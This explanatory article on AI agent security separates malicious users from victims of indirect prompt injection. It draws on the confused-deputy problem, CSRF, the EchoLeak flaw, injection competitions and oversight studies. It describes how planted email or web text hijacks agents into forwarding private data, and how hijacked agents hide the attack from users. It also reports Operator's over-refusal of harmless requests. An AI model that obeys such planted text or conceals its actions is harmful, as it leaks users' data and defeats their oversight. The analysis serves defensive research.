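# Victim users and malicious users: who bears the risk when AI agents cause harm

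## Who attacks and who is harmed when an AI agent does damage?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, meaning software it can operate to do things such as search a mailbox, send an email, make a payment or run code. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, adds that an agent keeps track of its work over many turns and plans its own steps towards a goal. An agent can do damage directly, whereas a chatbot's bad advice does none until a person follows it.

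Agents need permission to act, and users grant much of it. A user who wants help with email connects her mail account to the agent, which can then read and send whatever she can. This is called delegated access. An email from the agent looks to the recipient like an email from her. The developer builds the model or agent, and the deployer makes it available to users. One firm may do both.

Damage can start with the user. Misuse is harm that the user intends and asks the system to help with. A malicious user uses their own access to an agent to direct it to harm others. Developers train their models to refuse such requests. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should refuse.

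Damage can also start with something the agent reads. In an indirect prompt injection, someone places instructions in an email, a web page or a document for an agent to act on. If this works, the agent is hijacked and acts for the attacker with the user's access. The person who planted the instructions is a third-party attacker, neither user nor provider, and the person whose agent now works against her wishes is a victim user. A bystander is a person harmed by an agent they do not use, however the damage started.

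There is a direct form of prompt injection too, and here the vocabulary misleads a little. Ying, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentVisor*, treat the agent's choice of tool call as a function of what goes into it. In simplified notation:

T = A(S, U, C)

In direct prompt injection, the user is the attacker and adds text to their request to override the deployer's standing instructions. A customer who talks a shop's service agent into a refund that the shop's rules forbid is attacking the deployer, so direct injection belongs with jailbreaks when attacks are grouped by who harms whom. In indirect injection, the user is the target. Their request is harmless, and the adversary adds text to outside content that the agent fetches. The two attacks use many of the same tricks of wording, and either can lead to the same harmful tool call. All of the text reaches the same model, and Ying and colleagues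 note that current agents often fail to tell trusted instructions from commands in untrusted content.

A firm that releases an agent needs some reason to think the risks are under control. It can set out that reason in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The risk that remains after all the safeguards is called residual risk. In a safety case for an agent, the firm has to decide early on whether the user is someone to protect or someone to guard against, and any product with enough users will have both kinds.

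### Two cases in one mailbox

Suppose a user asks her agent to summarise her inbox. One of the emails contains a hidden line telling the agent to forward her latest bank statement to an outside address. The agent forwards the statement and then writes the summary.

Now suppose a different user orders his agent to email a list of strangers, pose as their bank, and ask for their account details, and the agent does so.

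The firms' own examples of the threat resemble the bank-statement case. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 illustrates an injection with an email that an agent has to summarise, in which hidden text instructs it to send out all recent internal communications. In Google's *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works*, a user asks the agent to look into a $389 electric bill, and a spoofed promotional email in the same inbox hides instructions to pull details from her mail and send them to an outside link. Email is a natural example because anyone who knows an address can put text in front of the agent, and the mailbox holds both the private material and the means of sending it out. Anthropic singles out the combination of private data and the ability to act as especially dangerous. The attacker doesn't need to pick a victim, since text planted on a public page can reach every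 agent that processes the page.

| | Forwarded bank statement | Fraudulent emails |
|---|---|---|
| Who intends the harm | The third-party attacker who wrote the email | The user |
| Who holds the account | The user | The user |
| Whose access the agent uses | The user's | The user's |
| Who bears the harm | The user | The strangers who receive the emails |
| Who can see it | The attacker; the user only if the agent reports it or she checks what it sent | The user, from start to finish; the strangers see an email but perhaps not the fraud |

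Two of the rows are the same in both cases, and they are the ones a computer can easily check. Each time, an authorised agent sent an email from an authorised account. The cases differ in where the instruction came from, which a list of sent mail does not record.

The row on who bears the harm is a simplification, because hijacking a user's agent can harm other people too. A leaked bank statement may also name the victim's spouse. An attacker could also plant an instruction that makes the victim's agent send fraudulent emails to everyone in her address book. Strangers would then lose money, as they do in the fraud case, and the victim would have to explain the emails. Telling the two kinds of case apart reliably therefore requires asking who intended the harm rather than counting the people harmed.

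### Neither kind of victim agreed to it

Consent alone does not explain the difference between the hijacked user's case and the fraud case, since the strangers harmed by the fraud are just as innocent and did not agree to it either. They accepted no terms of service, may not know the agent exists, and get none of its benefits. If anything, the hijacked user consented to more than they did, because she chose the agent, connected the mailbox, and may have clicked past a warning, though how much that click counts as consent is a separate question.

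The user's role does differ, and so does what a safeguard can rely on. If an agent asks the user to confirm before sending anything, a user who reads the question in the bank-statement case will say no, but the user in the fraud case will say yes because he asked for the emails to be sent. Any check that compares the agent's action with the user's request has the same limitation. It can catch the forwarding of a bank statement when the request was "summarise my inbox", but not the fraudulent emails, which are exactly what the fraudster requested.

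Refusal, by contrast, works against a malicious user but not against a hijack. A model can recognise an order to defraud strangers in the user's request. A request for an inbox summary contains nothing to refuse, and a model that declined it would be useless. Suspending the account also removes the attacker only when the user committed the fraud. After a hijack, it locks out the victim, while the attacker, who may never have had an account, moves on to the next mailbox.

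The strength of an argument in a safety case depends on who is attacking. "The user will notice and stop it" may be a decent argument about hijacks, depending on what users actually notice, but it doesn't apply to misuse, where the user is the attacker. "We can identify offenders and ban them" has some force against malicious users but very little against a hijacker who only sends emails.

### How OpenAI sorted the risks of Operator

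OpenAI had to draw these distinctions fairly early. In January 2025 it released Operator, a research preview of an agent that did errands like ordering groceries by using a web browser much as a person does, reading screenshots and moving a cursor. OpenAI later merged Operator's browser with its research tool in a new product and expanded on Operator's controls, according to the *ChatGPT agent System Card* (July 2025). The *Operator System Card* (2025), which reports the model's tests and safeguards, sorts risks by which party might be "misaligned": the user might ask for a harmful task, the model might make a harmful mistake, or the website might be adversarial. Webmail counts as a website here, so the bank-statement case belongs in the last category.

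OpenAI's rules prohibited users from using Operator for scams, spam and impersonation, which covers the fraud case. The firm also trained the model to refuse harmful tasks. It refused 97% of an internal set of new, agent-specific ones, such as illicit activity or buying illicit goods. The harmful request came at the start of some test conversations and in the middle of others. In one published example, the model declines to order regulated chemicals to a home address. OpenAI also blocked Operator from some websites and planned automated and human review to catch abusers after release. This caution made Operator refuse harmless requests more often. On the firm's standard test, it avoided needless refusals only 55% of the time, compared with 90% for GPT-4o, the chat model it was built on.

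The model itself can cause harm by making mistakes. Before adding safeguards to Operator, OpenAI ran the model on 100 prompts resembling ordinary tasks and found 13 errors that caused some nuisance. Eight were reversible within minutes. The other five included an email sent to the wrong recipient and a medication reminder set for the wrong date. The main safeguard was to have the model get the user's confirmation before completing a purchase or sending an email. In a test of 607 tasks, it did so in 92% of the cases that required confirmation, and OpenAI estimated that this reduced the risk by about 90%. OpenAI also had Operator refuse some high-stakes tasks, such as banking transactions, and added a "watch mode" on sensitive sites such as email, which paused the agent whenever the user looked away from the page or became inactive.

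**The website.** OpenAI collected 31 prompt-injection scenarios that had fooled some earlier version of the model. Without mitigations, the model was susceptible to 62% of them. Warnings in its prompt reduced this to 47%, and the final model was susceptible to 23%, or about seven. Staff who reviewed the examples by hand judged only one to be still truly concerning, and a separate monitor caught that one. The monitor watched the screen and paused the agent when it detected a suspected injection. It caught 99% of 77 attempts from red-teaming (testing in which people play the attacker) and raised a false alarm on 46 of 13,704 harmless screens.

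The 97% and the 23% don't show that Operator handled malicious users much better than malicious websites. The 31 scenarios were a list of past failures, so they overstate how often an ordinary booby-trapped email would have worked, and OpenAI cautions that not every one was a real concern. But a fixed list also can't include the new attacks people write after the old ones fail. OpenAI reports that after one red-teaming session found new attacks, it raised the monitor's catch rate from 79% to 99% in a day. The repair was quick, but before it the monitor had been missing about a fifth of the attempts.

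OpenAI lists the adversarial website as a class of its own, but its text then introduces prompt injection as "the final category for model mistakes". An engineer deciding what to build could reasonably group prompt injection with model mistakes. In both, the agent does something its user did not want, and the same confirmations and watch mode help with both. OpenAI calls these safeguards "speed bumps" for attackers.

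Classifying a hijack as a mistake by the agent is misleading when judging risk, because it leaves out the attacker. The error rate on 100 ordinary tasks is a fair first estimate of how often users will encounter mistakes, but it is a poorer guide to hijacks, because an attacker will reuse a trick that works. Someone who receives an email by accident will probably delete it, whereas a hijacked agent sends a bank statement to an attacker who wants it. The classification also makes user confirmation look more reliable than it is, because an attacker can try to influence what the user is asked to confirm. In OpenAI's own example of a successful defence, an email instructs Operator to fill in a survey and the agent asks the user first, but its question describes the email as coming from her.

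### Do the 2026 system cards keep the division?

Anthropic makes the clearest distinction between malicious use of agents and prompt injection. The agentic safety chapter of its Claude Opus 5 card covers them in separate parts, and its Claude Sonnet 5 card also lists them separately.

The tests also differ in kind. For malicious use, Anthropic reports that the model refused 89% of 61 prohibited coding requests and 93.75% of 112 harmful computer tasks. It also runs 61 coding requests that are sensitive but permitted, such as testing a website for weaknesses, to see whether the model still helps. It needs this second set because the same network scan can be a crime or legitimate work, and the model has to guess which kind of user it has. Another test assigns a political influence campaign to a version of the model with reduced safety training to estimate uplift, the risk with the AI system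 available minus the risk without it.

The measure in the part on injection is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that make the agent perform the attacker's action. The safeguards are also in different places. Some of Anthropic's products inspect incoming content before the model acts on it and block dangerous actions that the model attempts. Neither step requires judging whether the user is honest.

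OpenAI no longer groups prompt injection with the model's mistakes. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) puts it under robustness, next to jailbreaks, and puts the model's own unwanted acts, such as unauthorised transactions, under alignment. This fixes the old problem but introduces a milder one. Robustness groups attacks by technique, so it covers both direct injection, where the user is the attacker, and indirect injection, where an outsider attacks and the user is the victim. The line between robustness and alignment is also slightly blurred. One alignment test gives an agent a message board full of planted instructions to disclose private information or approve illicit access. OpenAI classifies this as unintended communication between agents, but from the user's side it looks a lot like indirect injection.

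The bank-statement case has become a routine test. OpenAI tested its always-on "dots" agents on simulated inboxes of 500 emails each, 166 of them attacks with aims that included getting mail forwarded. It counted no successful attacks in 100 runs. Other agents do far worse. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that in independent tests by the firm Gray Swan, attackers with 15 tries compromised the best model 2.3% of the time and the worst 94.3% of the time.

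Researchers divide the subject much as the firms do. Chu's survey covers 116 papers on the security of agents and explicitly excludes misuse by humans, such as automated phishing, which it leaves to "a separate literature". The survey therefore includes the hijacked mailbox, along with poisoned memories and rogue tool servers, but not the fraudster with a working agent.

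## What does the confused-deputy problem explain about hijacked agents?

When a hijacked agent forwards a user's bank statement, it uses a permission that the user gave it, but it does so for a stranger who has no such permission. In computer security, a program that is led to use its authority on behalf of someone with less authority is called a confused deputy. The term comes from an incident that Norm Hardy described in *The Confused Deputy* in 1988, and papers on agent security still cite it. The comparison explains how a hijack gets past ordinary access controls. It helps much less in deciding whether the user is the victim or the wrongdoer, partly because the user caused the damage in Hardy's incident.

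### The compiler that overwrote the billing records

Hardy calls his story "nearly true". It took place in the 1970s at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Customers could run Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can execute. They could also name a file for the compiler to write debugging output to. Tymshare collected statistics on how customers used the programming language. The compiler wrote these to a file in a system directory called SYSX, so the staff gave it permission to write files there.

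Tymshare kept its billing records in the same directory. One customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the place to write the debugging output. The operating system let the compiler open the file because the compiler had permission to write in SYSX, and the debugging output replaced the billing records. Hardy doesn't say whether the customer meant any harm.

Hardy rejects the obvious repairs. The compiler could refuse to write outside the customer's own directory, but customers had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse to write in SYSX, but the name SYSX didn't exist when the programmers wrote that code, and some people were entitled to put files there. It could refuse to write to the billing file by name, but then someone would have to change the compiler for every new sensitive file. He argues that the code was correct until Tymshare gave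 the compiler its extra permission. From then on, the compiler ran with authority from both the customer and Tymshare, and had no way to indicate which one it was using when it opened a file.

In *Capability Myths Demolished*, Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003) call this kind of authority ambient, meaning that a program exercises it without selecting it. They compare it to a world of doors without keys, where a door opens if the person walking up to it is worthy. When a program with ambient authority names a file, the system checks whether the program may open it, so the program's permissions apply no matter who prompted the action.

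Tymshare first added a system call that let a program choose which of its two authorities to use, but some programs needed more than two. Hardy came to prefer capabilities. A capability is a reference to a resource that also carries permission to use it. The compiler holds a capability for the statistics file, and the customer gives it a separate one for the debugging output. A customer who may not write to the billing file has no capability for it to hand over, so they can't get the compiler to write to the file just by knowing its name. Miller and colleagues call this property "no designation without authority".

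### The same fault in the inbox

In the bank-statement case, the agent is the deputy. Its authority is the access the user granted when she connected her mailbox. The instruction to forward the statement comes from a stranger, who can send her an email but has no right to read her mail or send anything from her account. When the agent asks the mail service to send the statement, the service confirms that the agent's credentials are valid and sends it. Nothing checks whether the stranger whose words led to the request had any right to make it.

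Better credentials don't provide that check. In SC Media's *After the identity fix* (2026), the engineer Nik Kale describes an agent that summarises a PDF containing hidden instructions, then changes a customer's email address to the attacker's and triggers a password reset. Every credential in his example is valid, short-lived and limited in scope. Checking them establishes who is making the request, but not whether the user asked for it.

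The software that developers use to build agents has this gap. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, audited the public code of three toolkits: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the payment firm Stripe's toolkit for agents. By default, all three limit which tools an agent can call, but none checks whether the values in a call are authorised. (He calls the limit on tools "capability gating", which has little to do with Hardy's capabilities.) In a demonstration with a mock payment system, he gave LangChain a model output that changed a merchant's payout account to an attacker's, and LangChain carried it out. He then added a check that compared the account with a list approved by the operator, and it blocked the same call.

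This preprint is by one independent researcher, who tested no live service, and developers can add such checks themselves. But a toolkit without them leaves the decision to the model. Mellafe Zuvic reports a related benchmark of 27 models in which the cheaper ones attempted the attacker's action 60% of the time on average, compared with 19% for the flagship models.

His remedy also suits payments better than email. A merchant has a few payout accounts and can list them in advance. People write to new addresses all the time, so a list of approved recipients for a personal mailbox would either block ordinary mail or grow until it protected very little.

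### A closer precedent in the web browser

Web browsers match the victim user's situation better than Hardy's compiler does. When someone logs in to a website, the site gives her browser a cookie, a small piece of text that the browser sends with later requests so that the site recognises her. In a cross-site request forgery, a malicious page gets her browser to send a request to a site where she is logged in. The forged request "inherits the identity and privileges of the victim", according to OWASP's *Cross Site Request Forgery (CSRF)*.

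*Defeating Cross-Site Request Forgery Attacks with Browser-Enforced Authenticity Protection* gives the example of a customer who logs in to her bank and, in another window, opens a page that contains a hidden form. The page submits the form to the bank as a payment order. The browser adds her cookie, so the bank receives a request identical to one she might have made herself. The paper considers the browser her deputy because websites treat whatever it sends as reflecting her wishes. One of its authors tested about a dozen sites where he had accounts and found four vulnerable, including a credit union, where the attack moved one cent between accounts.

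A 2007 flaw in Gmail closely resembled the hijacked inbox. *Robust Defenses for Cross-Site Request Forgery* (Barth, Jackson and Mitchell, 2008) describes how a malicious site could send Gmail a request that Gmail treated as part of the user's own session. An attacker could use this to add a filter that forwarded all the user's mail to another address. The user only had to visit a web page while logged in.

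In 2008, the most popular defence against this was a secret token that a website put in its own forms and checked for in each request. The attacker's page can't read the token, so its forged requests don't include it. Barth and colleagues also proposed that browsers state which site a request came from. MDN's *Cross-site request forgery (CSRF)*, a reference page for web developers, lists tokens among today's defences, along with checking a request's origin and limiting when browsers send cookies. These defences depend on the browser keeping the attacker's page separate from the bank's. An agent that reads a user's request and a stranger's email as one stretch of text has no comparable separation.

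A variant of the attack could get past these browser defences. The malicious page displays Facebook's real "Post" button and hides the rest of Facebook's page, so the user clicks the button thinking it does something else. Because she clicked the real button, the request carries the correct token and comes from Facebook's own page. Confirmation requests from agents like Operator are open to the same kind of deception.

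### Whose authority, and whose loss?

Hardy's compiler and the hijacked inbox agent share a design fault, but the user's role differs. At Tymshare, the user who ran the compiler harmed the company, while in a hijack an outsider harms the user who runs the agent.

The compiler also differed in having authority from two parties and instructions from only one person. The inbox agent has instructions from two people but only the user's authority, so Tymshare's first repair, which let a program choose between authorities, would not help it.

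Hardy briefly mentions a problem that resembles a hijack more closely, which he calls the "companion problem". Anyone who runs a program lends it their own authority. A Trojan horse exploits this by appearing useful while secretly using that person's permissions to do harm. As in a hijack, the loss can fall on the person who ran the program. However, a Trojan horse attacker wrote the malicious program, while the hijacker only wrote an email that a legitimate agent read.

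Shared agents most closely resemble Hardy's compiler. The security firm Quarkslab built a mock medical assistant that patients use to ask about their records. The assistant could fetch any patient's history by number. When a logged-in patient, John Doe, asked for another patient's history, the assistant provided it. Quarkslab then added a line to the assistant's standing instructions that limited it to the current patient's records, and the same request failed. But when John sent the assistant a web page about a diabetes study, with a hidden comment asking for the other patient's data, the assistant disclosed the records again. The demonstration ran on Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, so it is weak evidence of how easily the same attack would work on current models. Quarkslab eventually fixed the flaw without relying on the model, by changing the tool to compare the requested number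 with the identity of the logged-in patient.

The hidden comment is the usual technique of indirect prompt injection, but here the user supplied the page himself to get at someone else's records. Planted instructions in a document therefore don't prove that the user is a victim.

Quarkslab's fix also protects only some of the people at risk. It stops John from getting another patient's records, but it doesn't stop a stranger from using the assistant to get John's. Suppose John is honest, the assistant can also send email, and a stranger's web page tells it to send John's history to an outside address. The tool still hands over the history, because it checks only that John is logged in and that the history is his.

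| Case | Who prompts the harmful act | Whose authority the program uses | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overwritten billing records | The customer running the compiler | Tymshare's | Tymshare |
| Forged payment order | An outside website | The browser user's | The browser user |
| Forwarded bank statement | The stranger who wrote the email | The agent user's | The agent user |
| Another patient's records | The patient using the assistant | The operator's | The other patient |
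| Fraudulent emails | The user | The user's own | The strangers who receive them |

Only the fraudulent emails fall outside the confused-deputy pattern. The fraudster is allowed to send mail from his own account, and the agent sends it on his instructions, so the agent has no extra authority for him to borrow. Using Hardy's capabilities to control the mailbox would not stop the emails, because the fraudster would hold the capability to send mail and would hand it to the agent. The deployer's terms forbid him to use the agent for fraud, but the mailbox permission only determines whether he can send mail, so a stricter permission check would still let the emails through.

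Malicious users can still turn an agent into a confused deputy to get something they couldn't get themselves. For example, a customer might talk a shop's agent into a forbidden refund, which the customer has no power to issue. So the user of a confused deputy may be honest or dishonest, and a dishonest user may not need one.

Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, separate these cases by definition. They use a set of permissions R, where (user, file) ∈ R means that the user may access the file. Slightly simplified, their definitions are:

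- **Confused deputy:** (user, resource) ∉ R but (agent, resource) ∈ R. An employee who may not see the salary database asks an agent that can, and the agent answers.
- **Indirect prompt injection:** the instruction comes from a source that the system has not authenticated, and the resulting action does not serve the user's task.
- **Jailbreak:** an authenticated user asks for something outside the set of objectives that the agent may pursue.

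Under these definitions, the forwarded bank statement is an injection and not a confused deputy, because the user has a right to her own statement. Other work uses the term more broadly. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) applies it to any agent with legitimate authority that injected content redirects toward an attacker's goal, and the survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) describes the agent as a deputy that uses the user's privileges. The broad sense usefully names the design fault that these cases share. But a firm that claims to have solved its confused-deputy problem may only have stopped employees from reading each other's salaries, which is worthwhile but does not protect a user whose inbox agent is hijacked.

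### Can anyone repair a language model the way Hardy repaired the compiler?

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government body that advises on computer security, published a doubtful answer in December 2025. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, warned security professionals against likening the two attacks, a comparison many of them found natural.

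SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. A poorly written website builds a command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed, so a visitor who types SQL can get the database to run it. Programmers solved this with parameterised queries, which pass the visitor's text to the database separately, so the database never treats it as a command. Prompt injection looks like the same mistake, because the model acts on text it should only read.

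A database distinguishes commands from data, but a language model only predicts the next token, a small piece of text, from all the text so far. Developers can label the untrusted parts or train the model to give them less weight, but these measures add a distinction to a system that has none built in. David C concludes that, unlike SQL injection, prompt injection may never be fully preventable. He suggests thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". Engineers can repair a classical confused deputy, but with a language model they can only make successful attacks less likely and limit the damage. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, he writes, it may not be a good use for a language model.

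This limits what Hardy's remedy can do. The compiler had separate code for writing statistics and for writing debugging output, so programmers could attach the right capability to each. The model in an inbox agent doesn't have separate parts for the user's wishes and the stranger's. If the model holds a capability for the bank statement and the stranger's email fools it, the model will use that capability. Capabilities can still reduce what a fooled agent can reach, and *AgentCap* (2026) is one of several recent proposals to apply them to agents.

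Quarkslab appears to contradict David C directly when it concludes that the confused deputy "isn't an AI issue; it's an authorization issue". This is right for Quarkslab's own case, because John has no right to another patient's records however the model interprets his request, so ordinary code can refuse them. The claim doesn't extend to the forwarded bank statement, because the user has the right to send her statement to anyone and the question is whether she wanted to. *Silent Egress* (2026), which studies agents that leak data after reading a web page, makes much the same distinction between the traditional problem, where it is unclear whom the deputy serves, and the problem with a language model, where it is unclear what that person intended.

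One way around the model's confusion is to take away its privileges before it can misuse them. David C recommends a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes a party's text, its privileges drop to that party's. A stranger who emails the user can't read her bank statement, so an agent that has read the stranger's email can't either. The rule would stop the hijack, but taken literally it would also stop the agent from opening the next email, since the stranger can't read that one. David C's milder version keeps privileged tools away from a model that reads outsiders' email. Even so, much of what people want from an email agent involves reading an outsider's message and then acting on it.

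Siu and colleagues raise another difficulty: a perfect boundary between instructions and data would block instructions the user wants the agent to follow. A website should never run a visitor's name as a database command. But a user who asks a cooking agent to follow an online recipe wants it to obey the line "bake at 350°F", even though a stranger wrote it. They therefore allow outside instructions as long as the resulting action serves the user's task.

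That test is hard to apply, even in theory. In another of their examples, the recipe page tells the agent to pay for the ingredients with a particular card. The authors call this a violation because only the user should choose the card. Yet the part of their formula that checks the source of an instruction would allow it, since paying for the ingredients serves the task. The formula also assumes a function that identifies which text led the model to act, and the authors acknowledge that real systems can only approximate one.

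The test also works better when the user's request is narrow. A request for a summary rules out sending a bank statement. But if she asked the agent to deal with her email, and someone who appears to be her accountant has written to ask for the statement, she might want the agent to send it.

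## Can users see that their agent has been hijacked?

In the bank-statement case, the user asks for a summary of her inbox and gets one. The summary may be accurate without mentioning that the agent also sent her statement to a stranger. Whether she finds out depends on what else the product shows her and whether she looks at it.

### What reaches the user

Most agents write some reasoning about the task, call a tool, read the result, and repeat this loop until they are ready to answer. *Will the User Ever Know?* (Lee, Kim and Lee, 2026) describes a run as steps 1 to T, each with its own reasoning, tool calls and results. In this model, the user receives only the text from step T. Forwarding the bank statement was a tool call in an earlier step, and the stranger's email was a tool result, so she sees neither.

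Some real products ask users to approve certain actions, as Operator did before sending an email, and browser agents often let users watch the screen. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that most agent interfaces also keep a history of tool calls that users can open. They argue that these histories are too long and complex for people to inspect effectively, and they treat an attack as concealed in practice if the final answer contains no clue to it.

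They did not test this on people. The argument is convincing for a coding agent that runs commands for an hour, but weaker for an inbox summary, where the history might have five entries and one of them might be "send email". Even then, the user would need a reason to open the history, and a normal-looking summary doesn't give her one.

### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at the startup Aim Security found a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Word, Outlook and Microsoft's other office programs. They named it EchoLeak, and Ravia (2025) gives the firm's own account in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*. An outsider could email an employee and get Copilot to leak any information it was working with, including her chat history and any emails or files it had fetched for her. The flaw, publicly listed as CVE-2025-32711, scored 9.3 out of 10 on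 the standard severity scale.

"Zero-click" means that the employee did not have to click on anything or even open the email. She only had to ask Copilot an ordinary work question. When an employee asks a question, Copilot searches her mailbox and her organisation's files for relevant material, and the attack began when that search turned up the attacker's email.

Aim's first version of the attack required her to click a link. A later one required her to accept an invitation to an unfamiliar site, and the final version required neither. Training employees to avoid suspicious links might have stopped the first version but would not have stopped the last. Ravia writes that, as far as Aim knows, no user behaviour or administrator setting could have prevented it.

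She would have had little chance of noticing afterwards either. Copilot normally cites its sources, but the attacker could get it to leave out the malicious email. Aim's cofounder Adir Gruss told Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, that the user can't trace what happened. The data did not leave as an email, so her sent folder would have looked normal. An approval prompt would probably not have helped, since from her side Copilot was only answering a question.

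Nobody is known to have used EchoLeak against a real victim. Microsoft told Goldman that it fixed the flaw before any customers were affected. According to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, Microsoft's disclosure states that nobody had exploited the flaw in the wild, and Aim knew of no affected customers. Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* calls it the first "real-world" exploit of its kind, by which it means a working attack on a product in service, not an actual theft.

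This evidence comes from the company that made the product and the firm that found the flaw. Customers could hardly have confirmed or contradicted it, because a victim would have seen nothing unusual. The repair took about five months. Microsoft attempted a fix in April and found related problems in May, and Aim waited until June to publish.

### Hiding the attack as part of the test

EchoLeak was a flaw in a single product, but Dziemian and colleagues tested concealment across 13 models in a public competition called the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena. The security firm Gray Swan ran it with several AI developers and government institutes, and offered $40,000 in prizes. The 464 participants made 271,588 attack attempts across 41 scenarios: 18 with agents using tools such as email or shopping services, 15 with coding agents, and 8 with agents operating a computer through its screen.

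In each scenario, the participant controlled one piece of text that the agent would read while doing a harmless task. In one, a user asks her assistant to check for urgent emails. A hijacked assistant marks an email about a contract deadline as read and leaves it out of the summary. Hiding the email makes her miss the deadline, and it leaves no strange message in her sent folder for her to find later.

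In 32 of the 41 scenarios, an attack had to pass two automated checks to count as successful. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a judge scored the agent's visible reply against criteria that always included concealing the attack and sometimes included misleading the user about what the agent had done. Two scenarios used only the judge of the reply. The other seven used only the check on the action, so they counted an attack as successful even if the agent openly reported it. The published success rates therefore mostly, but not entirely, count concealed attacks.

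Participants succeeded 8,648 times, or in about 3% of attempts. Their success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even against Opus 4.5, they succeeded at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the final results.

Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and in about 53% of those cases its reply passed the second judge's concealment test. Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 took the harmful action in only 1% to 3% of attempts. When Opus 4.5 did so, its reply passed about 24% of the time. So hijacked agents' replies often failed the concealment test, even though participants were trying to make them pass.

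That is mildly encouraging, but the shares are rough. A reply could fail for reasons other than revealing the attack, such as not misleading the user enough. On the other hand, participants saw each reply before deciding whether to submit it for judging, so they probably held back many attempts where the agent had plainly revealed the attack.

Dziemian and colleagues warn against reading the success rates as real-world frequencies. Participants could see the whole conversation up to the point where their text was inserted, and they knew which action they had to trigger. A real attacker usually has to guess at both. The researchers call their results an upper bound, but only for single-turn attacks. An attacker who can see what a first email did before sending a second has an advantage that no participant had. Most of the models also ran with their step-by-step "thinking" turned off, and developers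 have since released newer models.

The researchers add that even a low rate matters when an agent reads thousands of outside texts a day. That is true, but the 0.5% is a share of attacks, not of all emails, so an inbox that receives 1,000 harmless emails a day will not produce five hijacks. To estimate how many hijacks a user should expect, a developer also needs to know how many attacks reach that user and how good they are.

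### Covert and overt success

The Arena mostly combines the harmful action and its concealment into one result. Lee and colleagues count them separately. For each run, they record whether the attacker's action took place and whether the agent's final response reveals it. The covert success rate (CSR) is the share of attempts that succeed and leave no sign in the response. The overt success rate (OSR) is the share that succeed and do leave one. Every successful attack is one or the other, so the ordinary attack success rate (ASR) is their sum:

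ASR = CSR + OSR

The researchers used AgentDojo, a public benchmark that simulates banking, travel booking, office work and the messaging service Slack. It gave them 949 pairings of a user's task with an attacker's goal. A language model, GPT-4o, judged whether each response revealed the attack. A response counted as overt if, for example, it mentioned the attacker's account number or described an action the user had not requested. They checked these judgements against a second model's judgements and human labels.

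Agents with similar attack success rates can differ widely in how many of the successful attacks are covert, meaning they leave no sign in the reply. In one test without defences, attacks on Qwen3-235B succeeded 37.62% of the time, and 29.72 of those percentage points were covert. In another, also without defences, attacks on LLaMA-3.3-70B succeeded 32.14% of the time, but only 2.63 points were covert. About four in five successful attacks on Qwen were therefore covert, compared with about one in twelve on LLaMA.

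The two tests used different attacks, so they don't show how much of the gap is due to the models. Both models are also old now. But the comparison does show that a developer who reports only the attack success rate leaves out something that matters a great deal to the user.

We can't tell whether a user would notice an attack just from whether it succeeded overtly or covertly. A user who skims an overt reply may miss the sign of the attack in it. A covert reply contains no sign, but she may still find out later when she checks her bank balance. Lee and colleagues tested single exchanges, so they couldn't measure these later discoveries.

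Finding out about an attack also helps with some harms much more than others. If a developer trained an agent to report everything it did, the covert success rate could fall close to zero even if the training stopped no attacks. A user whose agent had changed her password could then change it back. Knowing would help less with the bank statement, because the stranger would already have a copy by the time she read the report.

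### How well do people check an agent's work?

Users also need to question an agent's report, even when it is honest. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people do this with a coding agent. Each of the 36 participants used the agent for six short Python tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had an obvious defect that made an automatic check fail in two others, and had a silent defect in the remaining two, which broke a written requirement but passed the check. The researchers told participants in advance that the check covered only basic functions.

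Participants left 43 of 71 silent defects unresolved. In 34 of those 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the final code at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were about as confident when they had missed a defect as when they had fixed one.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than run the required check before accepting the code. Often they did the wrong thing, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. In five cases they produced output that exposed the defect but didn't recognise what it meant. Participants who resolved a defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 minutes for those who didn't.

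Participants improved with practice, resolving 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after they had seen how their first solutions did. A recent failure may also help. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible one, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. That second group had only six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat the difference as suggestive. If it holds up, hijacks would be harder to catch, because for most users they would come after a long run of ordinary successes.

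Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, studied people overseeing Operator. The researchers built websites containing 16 "dark patterns", which are designs that manipulate people into choices they might not otherwise make, such as a pre-ticked box that shares their data. Each of 22 participants did eight tasks alone and oversaw Operator on eight others. They oversaw it by watching a recording of it at work, which they could pause or skip if they disagreed with what the agent did.

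Oversight helped people avoid dark patterns in most tasks. They avoided pre-ticked settings 80% of the time when overseeing the agent, compared with 33% when working alone, and trick questions 82% of the time, compared with 45%. Tang and colleagues report that oversight helped in 14 of the 16 tasks, but in their own figures avoidance improved in ten, stayed the same in four and fell in two. In one of those two, forced registration, it fell from 40% to 25%.

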